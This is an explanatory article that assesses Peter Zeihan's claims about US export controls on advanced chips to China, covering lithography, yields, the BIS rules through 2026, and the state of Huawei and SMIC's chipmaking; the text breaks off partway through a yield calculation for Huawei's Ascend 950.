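# Peter Zeihan on US chip export controls against China

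## The export controls and the chipmaking they target

Peter Zeihan is an American geopolitical analyst who sees the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the end of China's technological rise. He worked for Stratfor, a private intelligence company, before founding his own firm, Zeihan on Geopolitics, in 2012. According to the firm's *Meet Peter Zeihan*, his clients include energy majors, financial institutions, universities and the US military. He also publishes a daily newsletter and has appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast and Bloomberg television. He argues more broadly that globalization is ending and that China is in decline. In his 2014 book *The Accidental Superpower*, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, he forecast "the dissolution of the free trade order" and "the collapse of Europe and China" within about fifteen years.

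An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before supplying listed goods or services to listed countries or firms. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence. Its China rules target both the finished AI accelerators (chips that train and run AI models) that a Chinese company might buy from the American designer Nvidia and the factory equipment China might use to make its own.

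### Printing a chip

A chip begins as a patch on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The factory coats the wafer with a film that reacts to light, then projects the pattern of one layer onto it, a step called lithography. Chemicals wash away the film where the light fell, and other machines etch the bare surface, lay down metal or insulator, or fire in atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring on top. Finer patterns fit more transistors into a given area, and each transistor uses less electricity.

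Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process as a "node", such as 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Decades ago the number matched a length on the chip, but now it is a trade name. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs, has a 7 nm process in which the closest wires repeat every 40 nm. Intel's "10 nm" process packed transistors about as tightly as TSMC's "7 nm". The numbers are useful mainly for comparing processes from the same company, where a smaller number means a denser and more efficient chip.

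The main limit on how fine a pattern a machine can print is the light it uses. As a rule of thumb, the narrowest line is k × wavelength ÷ NA. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.28 in practice and never below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 40 nm wide, repeating every 80 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and even with an NA of only 0.33 it prints lines of about 13 nm in a single exposure. EUV light is also hard to work with. The machine makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and because air and glass both absorb it, steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China.

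DUV can still produce features finer than its single-pass limit through multi-patterning. If a machine can print wires only every 80 nm, the factory can get them every 40 nm by printing half of them, then printing the other half in the gaps. Another method coats the sides of each printed line and removes the line itself, leaving two thin walls in its place; doing this twice gives four. TSMC launched its first 7 nm process in 2018 with DUV alone, so EUV is not strictly required at 7 nm. *A Seismic Shift*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, soon after the October 2022 rules, nevertheless described EUV as equipment "assumed to be a prerequisite" for 7 nm. EUV does reduce the number of passes needed. Each extra pass adds masks, etching and machine time, and a misalignment of a few nanometres between passes can ruin the chip.

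Those ruined chips lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The factory pays for the whole wafer however many chips work, so a lower yield raises the cost of each good chip. A simple model puts yield at e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.1, a phone chip of 1 cm² yields 90% and an AI accelerator of 8 cm² yields 45%. If the defects triple, the phone chip's yield falls to 74% and the accelerator's falls to 9%. For a $10,000 wafer with room for 60 accelerators, that raises the cost of each good one from about $370 to more than $1,800.

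These round numbers are illustrative, and actual yields are higher than the model predicts because designers build in spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. Still, a plant can achieve an acceptable yield on phone chips while scrapping most of its accelerators. A government can cover the extra cost with subsidies, but it can't as easily replace the machine time used on scrapped chips.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

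US officials stated a military aim for the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They argued that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described the goal more broadly. He said the US had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

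But the rules also affect civilian companies. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains why using a case from 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. Shell companies bought the chips instead, and the centres kept building world-leading machines with them. Because of that experience and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the Biden administration stopped trying to separate military customers from civilian ones.

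The rules for AI accelerators required a licence for any chip that could do 300 trillion operations a second or more and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition excluded processors for game consoles, which work alone, but not those that data centres connect by the thousand to train large models. Applications faced a "presumption of denial", so the licence requirement amounted to a ban, even for an American company running a data centre in China. A separate provision required a licence for a wide range of items destined for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, regardless of each item's own performance.

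For chipmaking tools, the threshold depended on what the factory in China made. It covered logic chips (processors) with newer, upright transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm and below, working memory at 18 nm or less, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. Chinese-owned plants making these chips faced the presumption of denial, while BIS would judge foreign-owned plants in China case by case. A plant already making them also lost access to much ordinary equipment. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to put the 14 nm line of SMIC, China's leading foundry, out of business. BIS also restricted parts that Chinese firms would need to build their own tools.

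Much of this equipment and nearly all advanced chips come from outside the US, so the controls relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology. Every advanced chip plant uses American tools and design software, so a Taiwanese foundry that made a restricted accelerator for a Chinese designer would break US law and could lose the American machines it depends on. The rule applied more broadly to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations subject to special licence requirements.

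The US persons rule barred US citizens, residents and companies from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence, even if the tool they worked on was not itself controlled. This mattered because toolmakers' engineers stay on site to tune and repair the machines. *A Seismic Shift* counted at least 43 senior executives at Chinese chip firms who were US citizens, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules. The tool restrictions took effect on 7 October, the US persons rule on 12 October and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October.

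### Four years of amendments

Washington had acted alone, and its officials admitted that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us." The most important countries were Japan, home to Tokyo Electron and Nikon, and the Netherlands, home to ASML. Both agreed in early 2023 to follow. Japan required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment from July 2023, and the Dutch required them for ASML's more advanced DUV machines from September. Chinese firms could therefore keep stocking up for most of a year. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a 2025 note from a New York research firm, observes that Tokyo Electron and ASML could also go on servicing machines that SMIC needs for advanced chips.

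Nvidia, meanwhile, had found a way around the accelerator threshold. Its A800 and H800 kept the computing power of the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. On 17 October 2023 BIS issued new rules to prevent this. WTTL's *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules* reported that they dropped connection speed as a test. The rules instead used "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers involved, so 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers give a TPP of 4,800. BIS also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop designers from avoiding the limit by using several small, efficient chips instead of a big one. Officials told Export Compliance Daily that this density test would catch the A800 and H800.

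Nvidia responded with the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory. That made it poor for training large models but good for inference, which means running a trained model.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Needs a licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
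| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free to sell until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Free to sell until April 2025, licences promised from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |

In December 2024 the outgoing Biden administration added 140 companies, nearly all Chinese, to the Entity List and restricted two dozen more types of chipmaking tool. It also controlled high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI accelerator, for the first time. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators, and a rule requiring foundries to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was restricted.

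The Trump administration was less consistent. On 9 April 2025 it sent Nvidia a letter restricting the H20. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it had assurances of licences and would resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to Chinese supplies of rare earth magnets. He also argued that selling the chip would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology and deny the market to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Rhodium saw this as a return to the policy Sullivan had ended in 2022, a "sliding scale" on which the US sells China chips a step or two behind its best. It doubted that Beijing would cooperate, and noted that Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already nominally ruled out the H20.

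In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's rival chip fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation does not. A laboratory in the US must test the chips before export. Shipments to China from any other country still face the presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy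 for Exports* (2026).

Beijing was slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. In August China let in the first deliveries for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent, under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing probably wants to build demand for Chinese chips rather than keep relying on better American ones, the motive that the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise gave in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

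Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in its third quarter, but on 17 November 2026 it told investors it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The January policy is still in place, but little trade happens under it.

The newest rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing. They could previously use banned chips over the internet, for instance in a Malaysian data centre, without importing them. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent there.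 That is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above that limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to keep serving those customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025.

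US policy reversals since 2025 have mainly concerned finished chips. Neither of the 2026 rules reopened sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, which still has no access to EUV.

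## Zeihan's case that the controls cripple China

Zeihan reacted to the October 2022 controls within days. In *China and Semiconductors*, Zeihan (2022) announced "the end of China's technological Rise" and asked how fast the fall would be. A business news site was circulating the piece with that opening by 12 October. In the text on his own site, Zeihan on Geopolitics, he wrote that one reason he doesn't see China as a more capable threat to the global order is that Washington can cut Beijing off from global technology "with what amounts to the stroke of a pen."

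### Why a cut-off might work

Zeihan originally argued that the US dominates the system for designing and making advanced chips, so it can order a cut-off and China has nobody else to buy from. In his account, Western companies, most of them American, design the chips in phones, data centres and advanced computers. Making those chips takes technologies, such as advanced lasers, that often belong to one or two companies in the US, Europe, Japan or South Korea. China makes most of the world's simple chips but relies on foreigners for research, invention and investment in anything more advanced.

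A country that depends on imports can usually find another supplier or learn to make the product itself. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explained why chips might be different. He described the controls as layers, each making the next harder to replace. If China can't buy an accelerator, it has to make one, and its foundries need foreign tools for that. If it tries to build the tools, its toolmakers need lasers and mirrors that may come from a single foreign firm. The controls also removed engineers who could have helped, and who had built up skills over decades that can't be captured in a blueprint. This is a stronger case than Zeihan's own, but it supports his conclusion that China would struggle to buy or build replacements.

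In a follow-up on Zeihan on Geopolitics later that month, he predicted that China would soon run short of skilled workers, design work and technical inputs, and that South Korea and Taiwan could fill only some of the gaps. He thought China would have to buy parts on the grey market, or pull chips out of other devices and put them into products they weren't designed for. He expected this "time-consuming, ugly, imperfect process" to hurt China's advanced computing, weapons and telecommunications.

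Zeihan based this partly on Europe and Japan being "largely on board", which was premature, since neither the Dutch nor the Japanese had yet agreed to follow. Sheehan pointed out that the new US controls on foreign-made chips did not extend to foreign-made chipmaking tools. Restricting those tools also required action by the Dutch and Japanese governments.

He also doubted that allied companies would accept an American veto for long. After Washington restricted satellite exports, the US share of the world market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later. Toolmakers could likewise redesign their machines to avoid American parts, and some people in the industry thought a chip plant free of US restrictions was possible in four to six years.

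The grey market did appear, though it didn't look much like the one Zeihan described. *No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. By Zeihan's own rule of thumb of about half a million accelerators per gigawatt, that would be roughly 750,000 chips. These are finished accelerators, far more useful than parts salvaged from other devices. In November 2024 Zeihan had called it "improbable" that China could divert enough shipments to meet its needs. The SemiAnalysis figure shows diversion on an industrial scale, though not that China has enough chips.

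### Did the Americans resign?

Zeihan also claimed in the follow-up that the controls had caused a "largely universal resignation" of American citizens working in the Chinese chip industry. This is the most specific factual claim in his early writing on the controls.

The US persons rule didn't require anyone to resign. Someone at a plant making only older chips could keep working there, and someone at an advanced plant could apply for a licence, move to other work or leave. That choice was still harsh because BIS would probably refuse the licence. The economist Hao Hong said at the time that American engineers had to choose between working in China and keeping their citizenship.

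Most early reports describe people stopping work. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, cited an estimate by the newspaper Nikkei Asia that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals, including company founders. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told its American employees to stop working on research projects immediately. Hong also reported that the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials were pulling their US staff out of a customer's factory, but those employees were not resigning from a Chinese employer.

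Some Americans at Chinese firms probably did resign, but none of this reporting shows that resignations were "largely universal". Zeihan was closer to the truth about the immediate damage. According to Sheehan, leading toolmakers had stopped servicing equipment in Chinese plants, and many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days. But suspended service does less lasting damage than resignations. An engineer who resigns takes years of experience away for good, while a company that has suspended work can resume whatever its lawyers decide is legal, and foreign toolmakers can send staff who aren't American.

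### What specialists expected

Many others also expected severe damage. Jordan Schneider, who runs the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote an essay on the controls for *Noema* magazine that autumn. ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* reprints parts of it. Schneider accepted that SMIC might already have made small runs of 7 nm chips, but thought that making them at scale without American technology would be "impossible for perhaps a decade or more". The US and its allies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on research over decades, and their tools and design software kept improving because so many companies used them.

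Sheehan expected a "truly devastating" effect in the first one to three years, as Chinese companies used up their stockpiles and fell back on older chips. He thought the effects would still be deep after four to ten years, but that by then China would be finding other sources of tools and parts, more likely from foreign companies that had removed their American components than from Chinese inventors. Beyond that he called the outcome "deeply uncertain", and thought China's chip industry might even emerge strong and out of reach of US controls.

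His reason was that access to foreign technology had helped keep China dependent. Chipmakers, designers and toolmakers improve by working closely together. Before the controls, the best Chinese designers had their chips made in Taiwan, so Chinese foundries lacked demanding customers. The foundries bought foreign tools whenever they could, so Chinese toolmakers had no good customers to learn from. The controls forced all of them to work together. In Sheehan's view, US officials were betting that losing foreign parts and people would hurt China more than this collaboration would help it.

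Zeihan ignored this possibility. He treated dependence as a permanent Chinese weakness, while Sheehan thought it came partly from trade that the US was now ending. The three largely agreed that China relied on foreign technology, that a few allied firms controlled the essential steps, and that the first years would be very hard. Schneider's estimate of a decade was nearly as pessimistic about Chinese manufacturing as anything Zeihan wrote. But Schneider concluded that the two countries faced "years of vigorous tech competition", and Sheehan allowed for a Chinese recovery. Zeihan, by contrast, said the contest was over. He gave no date by which China might recover and named no evidence that would change his mind.

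### Know-how and money

In August 2023 the Biden administration restricted American investment in Chinese AI and other technology with military uses. Zeihan thought Chinese companies needed American investors' know-how and connections but had little need for their money. He wrote on Zeihan on Geopolitics that Beijing had restricted the flow of capital abroad for 30 years, which gave companies at home a "bottomless supply of money". He predicted that without the know-how and connections, innovation would suffer and China's economic growth would "come to a halt".

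Zeihan was probably right that China wasn't short of money. ChinaTalk quoted a Reuters report from the end of 2022 that Beijing was preparing more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) of support for its chip industry, mainly subsidies and tax credits over five years. But money and know-how are harder to separate than he suggests. Chipmakers raise their yields largely by running wafers, finding the defects and adjusting the process, so a government that pays for years of poor yields is also paying for experience. It can also pay to recruit experienced people. Sheehan noted that many American, Korean and Taiwanese engineers had taken well-paid jobs in China before the controls, much as Taiwan had once recruited talent to build its own industry. The US persons rule closed that route to Americans and US residents, but not to Taiwanese engineers living in Taiwan.

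The prediction about growth hasn't come true according to official figures, which put growth at about 5% in both 2023 and 2024. Zeihan doesn't trust Chinese statistics, so he probably wouldn't accept this as a test, but it is hard to see how anyone could check the prediction without those statistics.

### Biden's barriers, Trump's tariffs and the chip sales

In November 2024, after TSMC chips had turned up in Huawei products, Zeihan compared Biden's approach to China with that of Donald Trump, who had just won re-election. He called Biden's approach "surgical". Biden built barriers around particular sectors, which required allies' cooperation and officials with enough expertise to check thousands of supply-chain steps. Trump's approach was "tariffs, tariffs, tariffs" with little enforcement. China got around the tariffs by mislabelling goods, exploiting the rules of the North American trade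 agreement or sending products through countries such as Vietnam. Zeihan said that neither strategy was inherently correct, that each had strengths and weaknesses, and that a hybrid might be best.

The contrast is overstated, because Trump's first administration also used technology controls. Sheehan traces the barriers to 2018, when the US persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML send its most advanced machines to China. Before Biden took office, Washington then cut Huawei off from chips made abroad with American technology and put SMIC on the Entity List. Biden's controls extended these measures to all of China.

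Zeihan became much more critical of tariffs once Trump applied them to advanced chips. *The Semiconductor Tariff Nightmare* (2026) called the January 2026 tariff "absolutely the wrong tool for the job". The rate depended on what each chip would be used for, which an importer often doesn't know. Customs officers would check later and could impose heavy fines, so he expected American manufacturers to avoid using the chips. The tariff covered a narrow group of accelerators, including Nvidia's H200. Zeihan didn't mention that Washington would use it to collect its 25% share of H200 sales to China.

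Zeihan's technology posts up to November 2026 don't name the H20 or the H200. The closest they come to a view on selling these chips to China is a September 2025 post, *Nvidia Purchases $5 Billion of Intel Stock*, in which he said that Nvidia was "willing to bend the rules" on China and was buying the stock to placate the Trump administration. But the administration had already promised Nvidia licences for the H20 by then, so the company was following US policy in that case.

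These sales are a problem for his original argument, since a president who can easily cut off China's chip supply can just as easily restore it. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* warned that the H200 could keep Chinese AI companies competitive until domestic chipmaking caught up, and that they would then drop Nvidia. If Zeihan is right that China can't catch up, they won't drop Nvidia, but each sale still eases the shortage his argument relies on.

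In *The AI Race: U.S. vs. China* (2026), Zeihan said that Beijing would rather not depend on imported chips if it could make anything "even partially functional" itself. This fits Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200, but differs from his 2022 expectation that China would scavenge for whatever foreign chips it could find.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a current US choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, with a middle path more likely than either. Zeihan's 2024 comparison left out the transactional option. He expected Trump to tax Chinese goods and didn't foresee him selling China access to American chips.

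### A breakdown for everyone

Zeihan also believes that the US and its allies will lose the ability to make advanced chips. In *The AI Race to Regression*, a 2025 video, he said the supply chain has 100,000 steps, 30,000 pieces and 9,000 companies. Many of those companies are single points of failure, meaning that production stops if any one of them does. In another video that year, on AI in warfare, he said that about half of the companies make one product for one customer. He expected the breakdown to be clearest in EUV lithography, which depends on ASML and hundreds of specialized firms around it.

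Zeihan expects the end of globalization to break the chip supply chain. He thinks trade barriers, wars and ageing populations will each eliminate some suppliers, and that China's own collapse will shut down much of East Asian manufacturing. In a 2026 interview on The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said a prolonged crisis in the Persian Gulf could also close East Asia's factories. Accelerators in a data centre last three to six years, so he expects that once production stops, governments and large companies will compete for the ones that still work and everyone else will lose access to AI. He thought rebuilding would take 15 to 20 years or longer, and called military AI "a problem for the 2050s."

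He gives no source for his counts, and they vary. In one video 30,000 is the number of pieces, and in another it is the number of steps. The bigger problem is that his argument implies the industry is far more fragile than it has proved to be. If 4,500 companies, half of his total, are truly irreplaceable and each has a 99.9% chance of surviving any given year, the chance that all of them survive it is 0.999^4,500, or about 1%, and the industry should have broken down long ago.

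The chip supply chain hasn't broken down, because companies keep stocks, find second suppliers and rescue those in trouble. Zeihan himself describes ASML absorbing its suppliers when they change hands. He also reported that production of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of accelerators, began in June 2026, despite the tariffs and the war with Iran. The main danger is a shock that hits many suppliers at once, such as a war over Taiwan, and the number of companies in the chain is a poor guide to how likely that is.

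If Zeihan is right that the chip supply chain will break down, the controls only hasten a loss China would have suffered anyway. They also help the US less than his 2022 pieces imply. In *The AI Race: U.S. vs. China*, he says that no country can make these chips alone and that America's advantage is its place in a coalition. On its own, he says, the US would be "at best in China's position." The controls therefore work only while the allied supply chain holds together, and he expects it to start failing within a decade.

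The breakdown might even favour China in one respect. Zeihan says that without EUV the world would fall back on DUV, and its best chips would be at about 6 to 8 nm. He says China already makes 7 nm chips that way, if inefficiently, so because of the controls it would have years of practice at the methods everyone else would then need. His answer is that China will collapse first, because its population is ageing and it imports so much of its food and energy. His long-term case against China therefore rests much more on demography and trade than on the controls the Commerce Department imposed in October 2022.

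## Can China make advanced chips? Huawei and SMIC

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. US controls from 2019 and 2020 had cut Huawei off from TSMC and from 5G chips. Early in 2023 Huawei hoped to sell only 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* noted that the launch came while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, and that Chinese state media called the phone proof that the sanctions had failed.

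Zeihan replied in a video a few weeks later. He had told viewers that China could make little better than 90 nm chips by itself, and that under sanctions 28 nm was "about the best they can hope for." He conceded, "Technically, I was wrong." But he compared the chip to a bulky tube television from a country he had said couldn't build a flat screen. He said China had copied TSMC's designs, hired away its people and spent without limit, and that the chip had cost five times what it should have and was about as good as the one in an average 2017 smartphone. He called it "a one off" and said that nothing about it was "replicable", because China had started the work before the sanctions, with machines and staff it could no longer get. He also warned that boasting about the chip might provoke Congress into banning all technology sales to Huawei.

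SemiAnalysis drew the opposite conclusion. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, wrote that the controls "are failing" and judged the processor comparable to Qualcomm chips that were one or two years old. If the restrictions stayed the same, they expected a true 5 nm Huawei chip in 2025 or 2026 and large AI chips soon after.

CSIS took a position between the two. It called the chip a legitimate breakthrough because SMIC had advanced despite controls meant to push it back. But SMIC still depended on American machines, and industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm plant needs. CSIS also warned against dismissing controls as useless because they miss some of their aims.

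Whether SMIC could repeat the feat depended partly on how it got its tools. Zeihan thought it had bought them before US export controls cut off sales, but according to CSIS the controls never fully cut off sales. From December 2020 the US applied a presumption of denial only to licences for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Hardly any equipment meets that test, because plants can sometimes reuse more than 90% of it between those chips and older ones. In about six months the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was still buying tools "for 28nm" in 2023 and using them for 7 nm.

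### Zeihan's technical claims

Zeihan was wrong to say that with DUV, a plant has to overhaul its factory and lithography system "from the ground up" for every new chip design. A new design needs a new set of masks, the patterned plates that shape the light, but not a new factory, and the same is true with EUV. Multi-patterning does add masks, so each new design takes longer and costs more to introduce, and Zeihan may have been exaggerating this disadvantage. SMIC went on to make three Huawei phone processors in a row on the same process, N+2.

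He also likened the Mate 60 Pro's processor to a cryptocurrency mining chip, which SMIC had made earlier. Clarke's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* describes the discovery of a 7 nm Bitcoin miner called MinerVa and says that informed people in the industry had fully expected it. SMIC was selling such chips by July 2022 and possibly a year earlier. But a mining chip is much easier to make because it lacks the dense on-chip memory of a phone processor, and Huawei's chip also had a 5G modem on the same piece of silicon. The comparison with 2017 phones also fails, because even in late 2018 only Apple and Huawei were selling 7 nm phones.

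Zeihan was closer to the truth when he said that 7 nm is the limit for DUV, though it isn't a physical limit. TSMC made more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month on DUV machines of a type that China could still import in 2023, and Patel and colleagues calculated that a 5 nm process with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre was also possible with DUV. They estimated that lithography would cost 55% to 60% more than with EUV. Because lithography is about 30% of the total cost, the whole process would cost about 20% more, before counting extra defective chips.

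SMIC has not yet reached the density Patel and colleagues had in mind. Its newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to the research group Epoch AI. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that the process was "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The SemiAnalysis forecast was therefore too optimistic, though Washington and its allies tightened the restrictions in the meantime. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be about 20% denser, which would be enough to reach the forecast density, probably in a Huawei chip due in late 2028.

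Evidence on yields is poor because it comes mostly from rumours. Zeihan said only that the unofficial figure for the Mate 60 Pro's chip was "nowhere near the industry standard". A figure of 20% also circulates, but PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* gave it for a later laptop chip supposedly made at 5 nm. Patel and colleagues dismissed reports of a 10% yield for the phone chip as "nonsense". Their sources put SMIC at about 0.14 fatal defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's rate on its 5 and 6 nm processes. For a 1.4 cm² phone chip, that means a yield of about 82%, against 91% for TSMC.

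Zeihan's fivefold cost is hard to reconcile with those figures. TSMC's first 7 nm process used DUV too, so most of the extra cost per chip would have to come from lower yield, with SMIC's at around 18%. He may have been counting the cost of developing the process, which is a fairer complaint but wouldn't stop SMIC from making more chips.

Few chip specialists seem to have answered Zeihan by name. CSIS and SemiAnalysis assessed the chip without addressing his comments on it. The most direct criticism is in *The Bleeding Edge of Semiconductors*, a thread on the industry forum SemiWiki about his video on Intel, TSMC and ASML. One member called the video "over-simplistic and factually incorrect in places" and complained that it ignored multi-patterning when comparing DUV with EUV. Another wrote that Zeihan was much better on commodities, demographics and geography. The posts are anonymous, but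 the complaint about multi-patterning also applies to his Huawei video, which never mentions the technique that made the chip possible.

### After the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei followed the Mate 60 Pro's Kirin 9000s with the Kirin 9010 and 9020 on the same process, then with the Kirin 9030 on N+3 in late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took a Kirin 9030 apart and found it about as dense as chips from TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC reached this density without EUV by using more aggressive multi-patterning and making each circuit's layout more compact.

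The performance is less impressive. Ahmad and Wagner compared the fastest core in Huawei's processor with the low-power core that an Apple chip uses for light work. Apple's was 20% faster at integer calculations and drew 1 watt, against 4.5 for Huawei's. They blamed both SMIC's process and Huawei's core designs. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimated that SMIC had been four years behind the leaders in 2023 and was six years behind with N+3. Zeihan said that China couldn't use DUV "to advance". SMIC has advanced, but by that estimate it has fallen further behind the leaders.

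There is no reliable current count of how many advanced wafers SMIC makes. In 2023 Patel and colleagues thought it could easily reach 30,000 a month at 7 nm, and they had heard rumours of 50,000. SMIC's finances don't settle the question. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, gave record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, but the AI-related demand that SMIC credited was for power, specialty memory and controller chips, none of which has to be made at 7 nm.

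Demand for SMIC's 7 nm capacity exceeds supply. Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this capacity was a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than Chinese design skill. James (2026) reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that in August SMIC was still China's only 7 nm-class foundry. TrendForce reports that another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, is moving into advanced production.

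Recent yield figures are no more reliable than the old ones. A news report reposted on SemiWiki gave an expected yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process, while Wccftech relayed a tipster's claim of 60% to 70% along with another leaker's view that it was made up. The safest assessment is probably that of a TechInsights analyst, quoted by Tom's Hardware, who expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because its wiring is so fine.

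### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators are a poor measure of what SMIC can do, because TSMC made many of their processors. In late 2024 TSMC chips turned up in a Huawei product, and TSMC stopped taking Chinese orders for advanced chips at 7 nm and below. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies (individual pieces of silicon) in 2023 and 2024.

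Zeihan concluded that the sanctions had gaps, and that without EUV China could get high-end chips only by diverting shipments. In this case, TSMC had instead manufactured Huawei's own design to order. Still, the episode supports his broader view that China depends on foreign factories, because Huawei would hardly have taken the risk if SMIC could have supplied everything it needed.

Three million dies would cover all of Huawei's accelerators in this period. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 of the Ascend 910B, which has one processor die, and 610,000 of the 910C, which has two. That comes to 1.52 million dies, or 1.9 million if a fifth of the chips failed during packaging. SMIC may have made some of these dies, but Huawei could have reached these totals without it. McGuire raises the possibility that TSMC made the vast majority of the chips, or even all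 of them. The Kirin phone chips are therefore better evidence of SMIC's ability.

The Ascend 950, which Huawei introduced in 2026, is a better test because Epoch AI expects it to rely much more on SMIC. Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm². The yield formula suggests why. Suppose SMIC has 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, somewhat more than the 0.14 that SemiAnalysis heard in 2023:

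- 665 mm² die: e^(−6.65 × 0.2) = e^(−1.33), or about 26%
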